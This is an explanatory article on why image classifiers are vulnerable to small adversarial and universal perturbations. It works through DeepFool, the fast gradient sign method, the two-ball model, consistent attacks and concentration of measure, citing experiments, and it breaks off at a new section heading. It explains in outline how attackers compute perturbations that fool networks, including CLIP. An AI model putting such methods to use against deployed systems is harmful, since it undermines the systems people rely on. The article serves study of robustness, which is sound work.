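# Why high-dimensional classifiers are vulnerable to small perturbations, and when one perturbation works on many inputs

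## What are adversarial and universal perturbations?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen for that input, that makes a classifier give a different answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the classifier is a neural network that names the object in it, and the change is too slight for a person comparing the two pictures to see. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that has this effect on most inputs, so someone can compute it once and add it to many photographs. Both kinds of perturbation worry people who build systems that act on images. They are also puzzling because the same networks label new, unaltered photographs well.

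### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a list of d numbers, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 3,072. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score is enough, and the label depends on whether that score is positive or negative.

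Two dimensions are enough to see the geometry. Let the inputs be points in the plane and let the score be

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10,

with the label "blue" where f is positive and "red" where it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where f is zero, here a straight line. The gradient of f lists how fast the score changes as each coordinate changes. In this example it is (3, 4) everywhere, and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. One unit of movement along the gradient raises the score by 5, while movement along the boundary leaves the score unchanged. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, and a direction perpendicular to the boundary is a normal.

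The point A = (4, 2) has score 10 and is blue. The score can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, so A's distance from the boundary, called its margin, is 10/5 = 2. The shortest step to the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6), which moves A to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is zero. A slightly longer step in the same direction turns A red. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general rule for a linear score f(x) = w·x + b: the smallest perturbation is −f(x)w/‖w‖², and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖.

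Neural networks usually have many labels, with a boundary between each pair where their two scores tie. The margin is then the distance from the input to the nearest boundary of the region that contains it. The scores are also not linear, so the gradient varies from place to place and the rule above holds only approximately. The DeepFool algorithm therefore treats the scores as linear near the current point, takes the step given by the rule, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the label changes. In practice it can stop exactly on the boundary, so it lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. DeepFool usually finds a very small perturbation, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible one.

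### One perturbation per input, or one for all

Write k(x) for the label that the classifier returns on x. The smallest adversarial perturbation of x is

r(x) = the shortest vector r for which k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

The length of r(x) is the margin of x, which is the distance from x to the boundary. The direction of r(x) is normal to the boundary at x + r(x), because x + r(x) is the boundary point closest to x. If the line from x to that point met the boundary at a slant, moving slightly along the boundary would lead to a point closer to x.

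A universal perturbation is a single vector v that meets two conditions, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, state as follows:

‖v‖₂ ≤ ξ, and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The budget ξ is the largest size allowed for v. P is the probability over inputs x drawn at random from some distribution, such as natural photographs. With δ = 0.2, v has to change the label of at least 80% of inputs. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose label actually changes. Unlike r(x), v must be the same for every x.

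Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal direction as a vector v such that, for most inputs x, either x + v or x − v gets a different label from x. This is a weaker condition than requiring the same v to work when added to most inputs, because the right sign has to be worked out for each input. For example, a second point in the plane, B = (1, 0.5), has score −5, so it is red and lies one unit from the boundary. Its smallest perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the opposite direction to A's. Adding v = (−1.26, −1.68), which has length 2.1, lowers every score by 10.5. A drops from 10 to −0.5 and turns red, but B drops from −5 to −15.5 and stays red. Subtracting v instead would turn B blue but leave A blue. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that a linear classifier with two balanced classes has a direction that fools every input, whereas a fixed vector can fool only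 half of them.

### How to measure size

Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm, the rule used to measure a vector's size. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry, so an l-infinity budget limits how much each pixel value can change but lets all of them change at once. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses mean squared error to compare images of different sizes. This is the squared l2 length of the perturbation divided by d, the number of entries, and its square root is the typical change per value.

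These measures convert into one another by a simple inequality:

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞.

The right-hand inequality becomes an equality when every entry changes by the same amount. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value shift by up to eight grey levels. For an image with 3,072 values, the l2 length of the perturbation is then at most √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

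*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models under the budgets that researchers commonly use for defended classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 images in ten classes, the budget is 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, it is 4/255 in l-infinity. Researchers commonly use 10/255 for universal perturbations on ImageNet, according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021). The table converts all four budgets, taking an ImageNet image as 224 by 224 pixels.

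| Budget | d | Largest l2 length | Largest mean squared error | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.00098 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.00008 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 | 0.00025 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 10/255 | 150,528 | 15.2 | 0.0015 | 10/255 |

The ImageNet budget of 4/255 is half the CIFAR-10 budget per pixel value, but it allows more than three times the l2 length. If the l2 length is instead fixed at 0.5 and spread evenly, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by about 2.3 grey levels, while each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image changes by about a third of a grey level. Whether perturbations shrink or grow with dimension therefore depends on how they are measured.

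### When does a perturbation count as a success?

So far, a perturbation has counted as successful if it changes the classifier's label, whether or not either label is correct. Other definitions take the true label into account. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare the new label with. Here x′ is the perturbed input and c is the function that gives the true label.

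- Prediction change: k(x′) ≠ k(x). The classifier's answer differs from its earlier answer.
- Error region: k(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the perturbed input.
- Corrupted instance: k(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original input.

All three definitions agree when the classifier labels x correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. The first assumption makes prediction change and corrupted instance the same condition, and the second does the same for corrupted instance and error region.

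The definitions can also give very different results. Suppose the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and the true label is "yes" exactly when two particular bits are both 1, but the classifier has learned to require those two bits and eighteen others. By the prediction-change definition it looks robust, because about half of its twenty bits start at 0 and changing its answer takes about ten flips on average. By the error-region definition it looks fragile, because two flips are almost always enough to cause an error. Setting the two bits that matter to 1 makes the true label "yes", while the classifier still answers "no" because some of the other eighteen bits are 0. A perfect classifier has no error region, so it has no adversarial perturbations by that definition. By the other two definitions, it may have them wherever a true boundary between classes runs close to an input. A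 theorem about "every classifier" may therefore cover perfect ones or not, depending on the definition it uses.

For photographs, the choice of definition matters less. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the three definitions nearly coincide in practice, because accurate classifiers usually label the original correctly and tiny changes rarely alter what a picture shows. The first reason is weak for older networks. CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier used in much of the early work, had a test error of 42.6% on unaltered images when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it for DeepFool. A fooling rate counts all changed predictions, including changes from one wrong label to another, so a 90% fooling rate does not imply 10% accuracy.

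### How researchers found them

Attacks that fool a learned classifier with small, deliberate changes are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered adversarial perturbations for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They picked a wrong label and searched numerically for the smallest perturbation that would make the network return it, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original. In one set of examples, AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled every altered picture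 an ostrich after a typical change of 0.0065 per pixel value, or less than two grey levels. They tentatively suggested that such inputs form pockets that are extremely rare but lie near almost every image, much as rational numbers lie near every real number.

Each of those perturbations was computed for one image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues asked whether a single vector could make a network misclassify nearly all natural images, and computed such vectors for six ImageNet networks.

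### What a theory has to explain

The perturbations are small, but their size depends on the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to measure an average l2 length of 0.27% of the image's length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. For two networks that read handwritten digits, the averages were 11% and 20%. More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that a mean squared error between 0.000001 and 0.0001 was typically enough to fool a network on 90% of images, which is a change of roughly 0.25 to 2.5 grey levels per value. Training against such attacks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under attack at 8/255.

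Random noise of the same size has little effect. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small network's accuracy to 0% with chosen perturbations of 0.058 per pixel value. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3, about five times the chosen amount, caused errors on 5% of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar contrast for shared perturbations with an l2 length of 4% of the average image's. One computed vector changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while random vectors changed 10%. Length alone cannot explain these results, so we also have to explain what is special about the direction.

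An explanation of universal perturbations also has to account for why one direction works on so many images. Better methods have since raised the fooling rates. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports single vectors within 10/255 that change more than 92% of predictions on each of five ImageNet networks.

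Some perturbations also fool networks that weren't used to make them. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data and tested one on perturbations made for the other. At their original size, these caused 5.9% errors. Enlarged to 0.1 per pixel value, they caused 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. Transfer between networks is therefore partial and depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. Universal perturbations transfer too. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other networks tested. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to text, with single perturbations that work across images, datasets, models and tasks.

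## Why does a small chosen perturbation succeed where larger random noise fails?

A chosen perturbation moves every input value in the direction that most harms the score. Random noise moves some values in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one, so most of its effect cancels out. When an input has thousands of values, the chosen perturbation therefore changes the score far more than noise does. This explains why noise has so little effect, but not why the decision boundary lies so close to the input.

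### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear score f(x) = w·x + b. Suppose that each of the d values may change by at most e. Changing value i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ, so the largest possible increase comes from adding e wherever the weight is positive and subtracting e wherever it is negative. The total increase is

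e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = e‖w‖₁.

The l1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. An attacker can lower the score by the same amount if they reverse every sign in the perturbation.

If a coin toss decides each sign, the average change in the score is zero. The variances of the terms add up to e²(w₁² + … + w_d²), so the typical change is the square root of that sum, e‖w‖₂.

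If every weight has size 1, changing each of the d input values by e moves the score by e·d with the chosen signs and by about e·√d with random signs. For an ImageNet input with d = 150,528 and a change of one grey level per value (e = 1/255), the score moves by about 590 with the chosen signs and about 1.5 with random signs. The chosen perturbation would change the class of an input with a score of 100, whereas random noise would have to shift the score by more than 60 standard deviations to do the same.

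The gap between the chosen perturbation and random noise is smaller when the weights are unequal. If only one weight is nonzero, only one input value matters, and a random sign is right half the time. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the ratio of the two effects is about 0.8√d, or 310 for ImageNet.

When the budget limits the l2 length instead, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the chosen perturbation to move the score equally far, whatever the weights. A step of length r along the normal changes the score by r‖w‖₂. A random step of the same length has d perpendicular components whose squares add up to r², so its component along the normal is typically about r/√d, and it changes the score by only about r‖w‖₂/√d.

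Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the training loss at the input and changes every value by e in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a change of 0.25 per value produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a more complex network. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15% in a convolutional network. These changes are large compared with 8/255, though they justify the one for MNIST by noting that its pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper. Still, the method needed only one gradient and no search, as one would expect if the score is roughly linear over that distance.

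### Why dimension alone settles nothing

The score that an attacker has to overcome can also grow with d. Suppose the values in one class average 0.05, those in the other average −0.05, and all weights are 1. A typical input then has a score of ±0.05d, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the score by about 0.031d. With d = 3,072, the attacker can move the score by 96 but needs to move it by 154. With d = 150,528, the attacker can move it by 4,722 but needs 7,526. The attack fails in both cases, and adding more dimensions of the same kind would not make it succeed.

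Small margins can also arise in very few dimensions. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin proposed a mechanism called boundary tilting, in which the boundary leans towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, if one class is at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), the score x₁ separates them with a margin of 1. The score x₁ + 10x₂ gives both points the same values, because their second coordinate is zero, but its gradient is (1, 10), which has length √101, so the margin falls to about 0.1. Both scores classify the data correctly, so training that rewards only correct answers does not favour the one with the larger margin.

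Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, describe high-dimensional dot products as neither necessary nor sufficient to explain adversarial images. The linear argument still explains the ratio between the sizes of chosen and random perturbations, but not how large either has to be.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, answer that question for linear classifiers in terms of how distinguishable the classes are. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, with means μ₁ and μ₂, and that the classifier makes no mistakes. The margin of an input from the positive class is then f(x)/‖w‖₂, and the margin of one from the negative class is −f(x)/‖w‖₂. When we average over both classes, the constant b cancels, leaving

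average margin = w·(μ₁ − μ₂) / (2‖w‖₂) ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂.

The inequality holds because a vector's component in any direction is at most its length. So if the class means are close together, every accurate linear classifier has a small average margin. For a classifier with error rate R and no constant term, Fawzi and colleagues add 2MR to the limit, where M is the maximum length of an input. The extra term is needed because a classifier that is often wrong can be very robust, for example by giving almost every input the same label.

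Fawzi and colleagues use the example of square images that contain one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by adding up the brightness, but its margin is only a√d. If a = 0.1/√d, the margin is 0.1 whatever the dimension. If a is fixed, the margin grows as √d, as in the objection above. For four-pixel images, they also give a quadratic classifier that responds to the line's direction, which a linear classifier cannot do. It is equally accurate, and its average margin is 0.71 whatever the value of a.

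Fawzi and colleagues also tested linear classifiers on images of handwritten 4s and 5s, scaled to length 1. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72. A classifier with a test error of 7% had an average margin of only 0.08, while random noise had to reach a length of 0.97 before 1% of noise vectors changed the answer. The images have 784 pixels, so under the √d rule the component of the noise along the normal has a standard deviation of 1/28 of the noise's length. One noise vector in a hundred goes more than 2.33 standard deviations in the harmful direction, so the noise should have to be 28/2.33, or 12.0, times as long as the margin. This is close to the measured ratio of 0.97/0.08, or about 12.1.

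### The two-ball model

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set out to show with a simple model that a classifier can be accurate and resistant to random noise yet vulnerable to chosen perturbations. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The centres lie on the first axis at −s and +s, so for small s the balls overlap almost completely. The classifier assigns a point to class 0 if its first coordinate is negative and to class 1 otherwise.

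The inputs can be spread unevenly through each ball, as long as the probability density is nowhere more than a constant A times the density of an even spread. An even spread has A = 1. The condition rules out distributions that pack much of their probability into a very small volume, and the guarantees below weaken in proportion to A.

A classifier can separate two balls that overlap this heavily because, in high dimensions, a random point in a ball almost always has a small first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to nearly 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. With s = 0.05, the first coordinates of the two classes cluster around −0.05 and +0.05 with a spread of 0.01, so the boundary at zero is five standard deviations from the center of each cluster.

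Sutton and colleagues turn this into explicit bounds. The probability that the classifier is right is at least

1 − ½A(1 − s²)^(d/2) (Theorem 4).

For s = 0.05, d = 10,000 and A = 1, the classifier makes at most about 1.8 mistakes per million inputs. Next, for a perturbation of length r, where r is at least s, the probability that some perturbation of that length or less produces a wrong answer is at least

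1 − ½A(1 − (r − s)²)^(d/2) (Theorem 5).

A perturbation of length r = 0.1 fails to cross the boundary for at most 1.8 inputs per million, because almost every input lies about 0.05 from the boundary. The inputs themselves have a length of about 1.

Theorem 1 deals with noise. It takes one fixed input at distance m from a flat boundary and adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius r, which is at least m. The harmful noise vectors are those that end up across the boundary, and they fill a cap cut off from the ball. By Pythagoras, the flat face of the cap has radius √(r² − m²), and the whole cap fits inside half a ball of that radius. Dividing the volume of the half-ball by the volume of the full noise ball gives

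P(noise changes the label) ≤ ½(1 − m²/r²)^(d/2).

The table applies this bound to an input at the typical distance of 0.05, with d = 10,000.

| Radius of the noise | Multiple of the margin | Largest possible chance of a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | about 10⁻⁶²⁵ |
| 0.25 | 5 | about 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 0.5 | 10 | about 10⁻²² |
| 2.5 | 50 | 7% |

Noise starts to matter only when its length approaches √d times the margin, here 100 × 0.05 = 5.

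When both the input and the noise vary, Theorem 6 bounds the chance of a wrong answer by A(1 − (s/(1 + r))²)^(d/2), which is about 0.4% for noise of radius 0.5. For evenly spread inputs, the actual chance is about four in a million. This is still far higher than the chance for a typical input, because a few inputs lie unusually close to the boundary or already on the wrong side. In simulations with s = 0.05, Sutton and colleagues found that wrong answers remained rare in high dimensions with noise of radius 2.5. A normal approximation gives a rate of about 3% for d = 10,000.

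The harmful direction is also easy to find. The classifier's score depends only on the first coordinate, so the gradient of any loss that increases with the error points along the first axis. By Theorem 7, this is the direction of the shortest attack for almost every input. An attacker who can compute one gradient can therefore find it without searching, whereas someone testing the classifier with noise would hardly ever see a failure. In the same model, a perturbation that pushes one input well past the boundary usually also works on other inputs of the same class.

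### What dimension does in this model

The model assumes a value for s, so it doesn't prove that margins must be small. High dimension allows small margins to coexist with high accuracy. To keep the boundary five standard deviations from each cluster, s has to be about 5/√d, which is 0.05 for d = 10,000 and 0.013 for d = 150,528. In two or three dimensions, classes whose centres were this close together would be impossible to tell apart. But a high-dimensional problem can also have well-separated classes with s = 0.5, and then every successful perturbation is large.

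Sutton and colleagues also consider a case with no margin, where they cut a single ball in half through its centre and give one half to each class. A perfect classifier still exists, but inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. An input's distance from the boundary is then about as large as the noise component along the normal, since both shrink as 1/√d. If the noise ball has the same radius, 1, noise points towards the boundary half the time and goes far enough to cross it in half of those cases, so it changes about a quarter of the labels however large d becomes. Noise fails to reveal the vulnerability only when typical inputs are much farther from the boundary than the noise moves them along the normal.

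How the noise scales with d matters for the same reason. Sutton and colleagues conclude that finding vulnerability by random sampling requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. This is true if the length of the noise stays at a fixed multiple of the margin. If each value instead receives noise of a fixed size, the total length grows as √d, which exactly offsets the loss from spreading the noise over more directions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value moves an input by about 0.1 along the normal in any dimension. Sutton and colleagues warn that their result must be applied carefully to noise measured per value.

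### Boundaries that are not flat

A neural network's boundary is rarely a single flat surface, so Sutton and colleagues extend the model to boundaries that rise above or dip below a plane by varying amounts. Any line perpendicular to the plane must cross the boundary exactly once, which excludes folds and closed pockets. The data may follow any distribution, but the bounds depend on the probability that an input lies a given distance from the plane and the probability that the boundary near that input is far from the plane. Both probabilities must be known or assumed to calculate the bounds.

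The result about noise also requires the boundary's slope relative to the plane to be at most L. The exponential part of the bound then contains (t/r − L)² in place of m²/r², where t is a distance no larger than the typical distance from the data to the plane. This part helps only if L is smaller than t/r, so when the noise is long, the bound guarantees very little unless the boundary slopes gently. If the noise is ten times as long as that typical distance, the boundary must rise by less than one unit for every ten units along the plane, a tilt of less than six degrees. If the noise is five times as long, the limit is one in five.

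### Experiments with random noise

Sutton and colleagues compared chosen and random perturbations on four image datasets. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and six types of sign from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, they trained a separate convolutional network to distinguish each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, and 20,480 validation images.

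For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and moved the image along it in a straight line. They tried 256 evenly spaced lengths up to 5 and recorded the shortest that changed the label. If any length worked, they drew 2,000 random vectors from a ball whose radius they set to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if even one of the 2,000 vectors changed its label. The table gives results on test images. Except for ImageNet, each figure is the median over pairs of consecutively numbered classes.

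| Images | Accuracy | Changed by the chosen attack | Changed by noise, 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.52% | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

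The noise percentages cover only images on which the chosen attack had worked. They count noise as successful if it changed an image's label at least once in 2,000 attempts, so they overstate how often a single random perturbation succeeds. In one example from CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as the attack changed the label of a picture of a cat in 83 of the 2,000 attempts, and the label of a picture of an aeroplane in four. Across all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, the share of test images whose label changed with noise of this relative length ranged from about 5% to 59%.

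As the model suggests, noise affects the networks far less than a shorter chosen perturbation does, and it affects them least on ImageNet, where d is about 49 times larger than on CIFAR-10. The comparison with ImageNet does not isolate the effect of dimension, though, because the networks, the training and the number of classes also differ.

### How well does the theory predict the numbers?

If the boundary is flat and the attack's length equals the margin, Theorem 1 limits how often random noise can change the label. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the chance that a single noise vector changes the label is at most 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the noise is five times as long as the attack, and at most 10⁻⁷ when it is ten times as long. With 2,000 attempts per image, noise should therefore change the label of practically no images at five times the length and at most 0.02% at ten times. Sutton and colleagues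 observed 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. The theorem is correct, so at least one of the two assumptions must fail for these images.

The attacks may have been longer than necessary. Sutton and colleagues point out that their attack length gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. They computed one gradient at the original image and kept to that direction, whereas DeepFool recomputes the gradients after every step. Their attack also did not reach the boundary within a length of 5 for 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and 47% of the Fashion-MNIST images. The boundary may be farther away than that for some of these images, but for others the gradient probably pointed in a poor direction.

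We can calculate how much longer than necessary the attacks would have to be. For 2,000 noise vectors to have an even chance of producing at least one change, a flat boundary must lie about 3.4 standard deviations away, measured along the normal. With d = 3,072 and noise ten times as long as the attack, that distance is 3.4 × 10/√3,072, or 0.61 of the attack's length. An attack 1.6 times the necessary length would therefore explain a change at this noise level. With noise five times as long as the attack, the attack would have to be 3.3 times the necessary length, and with noise twice as long, about 8 times. This would explain the CIFAR-10 results if roughly 41% of attacks were at least 1.6 times the necessary length, 3% were at least 3.3 times and very few were longer than that, which is quite believable for a crude attack.

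The two example images fit this explanation. For the cat, the attack had a length of 1.94, and 4.15% of the longer noise vectors changed the label. A flat boundary 0.61 from the image, less than a third of the attack's length, would produce that rate. For the aeroplane, the attack had a length of 0.39, and a flat boundary 0.20 from the image would produce the observed rate.

The other possibility is that the boundary bends towards the image. Noise would then meet it in many directions, even if the attack had found the closest point. The longer noise added to the cat has a length of 19.41, or about 89 grey levels per value, so the theorem applies only if the boundary stays flat far outside the region of natural photographs, which is a demanding assumption. The ImageNet results are also harder to explain by poor attacks alone. Noise ten times as long as the attack would have an even chance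 of changing a label there only if the attack were more than eleven times as long as necessary. That would have to be true of only about 2% of the images, but the attack would have to be very poor on those images.

Telling the explanations apart would require running a stronger attack on the same images and repeating the comparison with its shorter lengths, which the experiments don't do. Both effects may well be present. The prediction for CIFAR-10 is also much further off in probability than in length. At ten times the attack's length, the predicted probability is wrong by a factor of at least 2,000. With a flat boundary and a perfect attack, noise would have to be about 16 times as long as the attack to change half of the images, and in the experiment noise ten times as long already changed 41%. The exponential in the theorem turns a modest error in length into a large error in probability,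 so the √d rule is a useful guide to how long noise has to be, but not to how often it succeeds.

### Training on noise

If random noise rarely points in the harmful direction, training a network on noisy images should do little to protect it from attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their original network had an error rate of 89.4% under the fast gradient sign attack. The error rate was 86.2% after training with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with each pixel's change drawn uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25. Training on attacked images lowered it to 17.9%.

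Sutton and colleagues found similar results on nine pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. With the strongest per-value noise, between −1 and 1, average test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 84.1%, while the share of correctly classified images open to attack stayed at about 90%. Successful attacks became somewhat longer for several pairs. This may partly be because the less accurate networks misclassified more images near the boundary, which the attack figures exclude.

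### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

The classifier in the two-ball model already uses the best available boundary, so an attack that crosses it makes the input more typical of the other class than of its own. Photographs of animals seem to be different, because people see the same animal before and after the attack. An explanation of adversarial images therefore has to separate a classifier's mistakes from real changes of class.

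Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, distinguish precisely between fooling a linear classifier and changing the true label. The true label of an input x depends on a score u·x, while the trained classifier uses w·x. They call an attack v consistent if adding it to x changes the classifier's answer but not the true score, which requires u·v = 0. Such an attack moves x parallel to the true boundary and across the learned one.

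Split w into a part parallel to u and a part perpendicular to it, w⊥. A consistent attack can use only the perpendicular part. Under an l2 budget r, Vilucchio and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when

r‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|.

An unrestricted attack requires r‖w‖₂ ≥ |w·x|. If c is the cosine of the angle between u and w, then ‖w⊥‖₂ = √(1 − c²)‖w‖₂, so a consistent attack needs a perturbation 1/√(1 − c²) times as large. This factor is about 1.15 for c = 0.5 and about 7 for c = 0.99. If the two boundaries coincide, no consistent attack exists, however large r is. This is the case in the two-ball model if we take the first coordinate as the true score.

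The tilted boundary from earlier in this section is near the opposite extreme. If the true score is x₁ and the learned score is x₁ + 10x₂, the point (1, 0) has a margin of 0.0995. The perturbation (0, −0.1) is only slightly longer than that, and it reaches the learned boundary without changing the true score. Boundary tilting therefore produces the kind of vulnerability that puzzles people in photographs, where the classifier's answer changes even though the object is the same.

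Vilucchio and colleagues also calculate the probability that a consistent attack exists when inputs follow a normal distribution. If the inputs have a typical length of 1 and vary equally in all directions, this probability is 2Φ(r√d·√(1 − c²)) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With d = 10,000 and r = 0.05, an unrestricted attack succeeds on practically every input, while a consistent attack exists for 97% of inputs when c = 0.9 and for 52% when c = 0.99. If the learned direction differs from the true one, however slightly, the proportion of inputs with a consistent attack approaches 100% as d grows with a fixed l2 budget.

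If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a classifier's vulnerability also depends on which directions its misaligned weight is on. Vilucchio and colleagues compared two classifiers with the same alignment and found that the one with its misaligned weight on directions in which the data vary little was more vulnerable than the one with it on directions in which they vary a lot. Weight on a direction with little variation hardly affects the scores of ordinary inputs, but an attacker can still use it, as in the tilted example.

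More training data helps by improving the alignment. When the number of examples grows in proportion to d, errors under attack fall as the number of examples per dimension rises, and they fall faster for consistent attacks than for unrestricted ones. But under the analysis's assumptions about the true weights, no estimation method reaches perfect alignment with a finite number of examples per dimension, so some vulnerability always remains. The effect of adding features is less clear. Over the range that Vilucchio and colleagues plotted, more features reduced the total error under consistent attack but slightly increased the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Both trends reverse in the limit of very many features.

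These results probably understate the problem in one respect. Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the true label fixed, because an input can move towards the true boundary without crossing it. The rate of label-preserving errors lies between the rates for consistent and unrestricted attacks.

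## Does high-dimensional geometry make vulnerability unavoidable?

The models so far have flat or nearly flat boundaries. In 2018 several groups proved theorems that hold for boundaries of any shape, and so for any classifier. They show that if the inputs spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, almost every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong or labels differently, and no training method can prevent this. The theorems differ mainly in which distributions they cover and in whether they require the classifier to make mistakes.

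### Concentration of measure

All of these theorems rest on concentration of measure, which is easiest to see on a sphere. If we pick a random point on the sphere of radius 1 around the origin in d dimensions, each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size, as in the two-ball model. For large d, the first coordinate roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d.

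If we take the half of the sphere where the first coordinate is negative and add every point within 0.1 of it, the enlarged set covers 55% of the sphere in three dimensions, 84% in 100 dimensions and 98.7% in 500. In 3,072 dimensions, it misses only one or two parts in 100 million. In d dimensions, a distance of a few multiples of 1/√d is enough to reach almost the whole sphere from that half.

Other sets of the same size do at least as well. The expansion of a set by b consists of the set itself and every point within distance b of it. Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality shows that no set covering half of the sphere has a smaller expansion than the half-sphere. Breaking the set into scattered pieces only gives it more border and therefore more neighbours. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use an explicit version, in which the expansion of any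 such set covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)b²/2)

of the sphere. For b = 3/√d and large d, this is about 99.3%.

The concentration function α(b) measures the same property for any distribution. Take a set S with probability at least one half, expand it by b, and see how much probability remains outside. The largest remainder that any such S can leave is α(b):

α(b) = the largest value of 1 − P(S expanded by b), over all S with P(S) ≥ ½.

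A distribution is concentrated if α(b) is tiny even when b is much smaller than the typical distance between two inputs. Points spread evenly over a sphere are concentrated in this sense, although no small region contains many of them.

### Errors on concentric spheres

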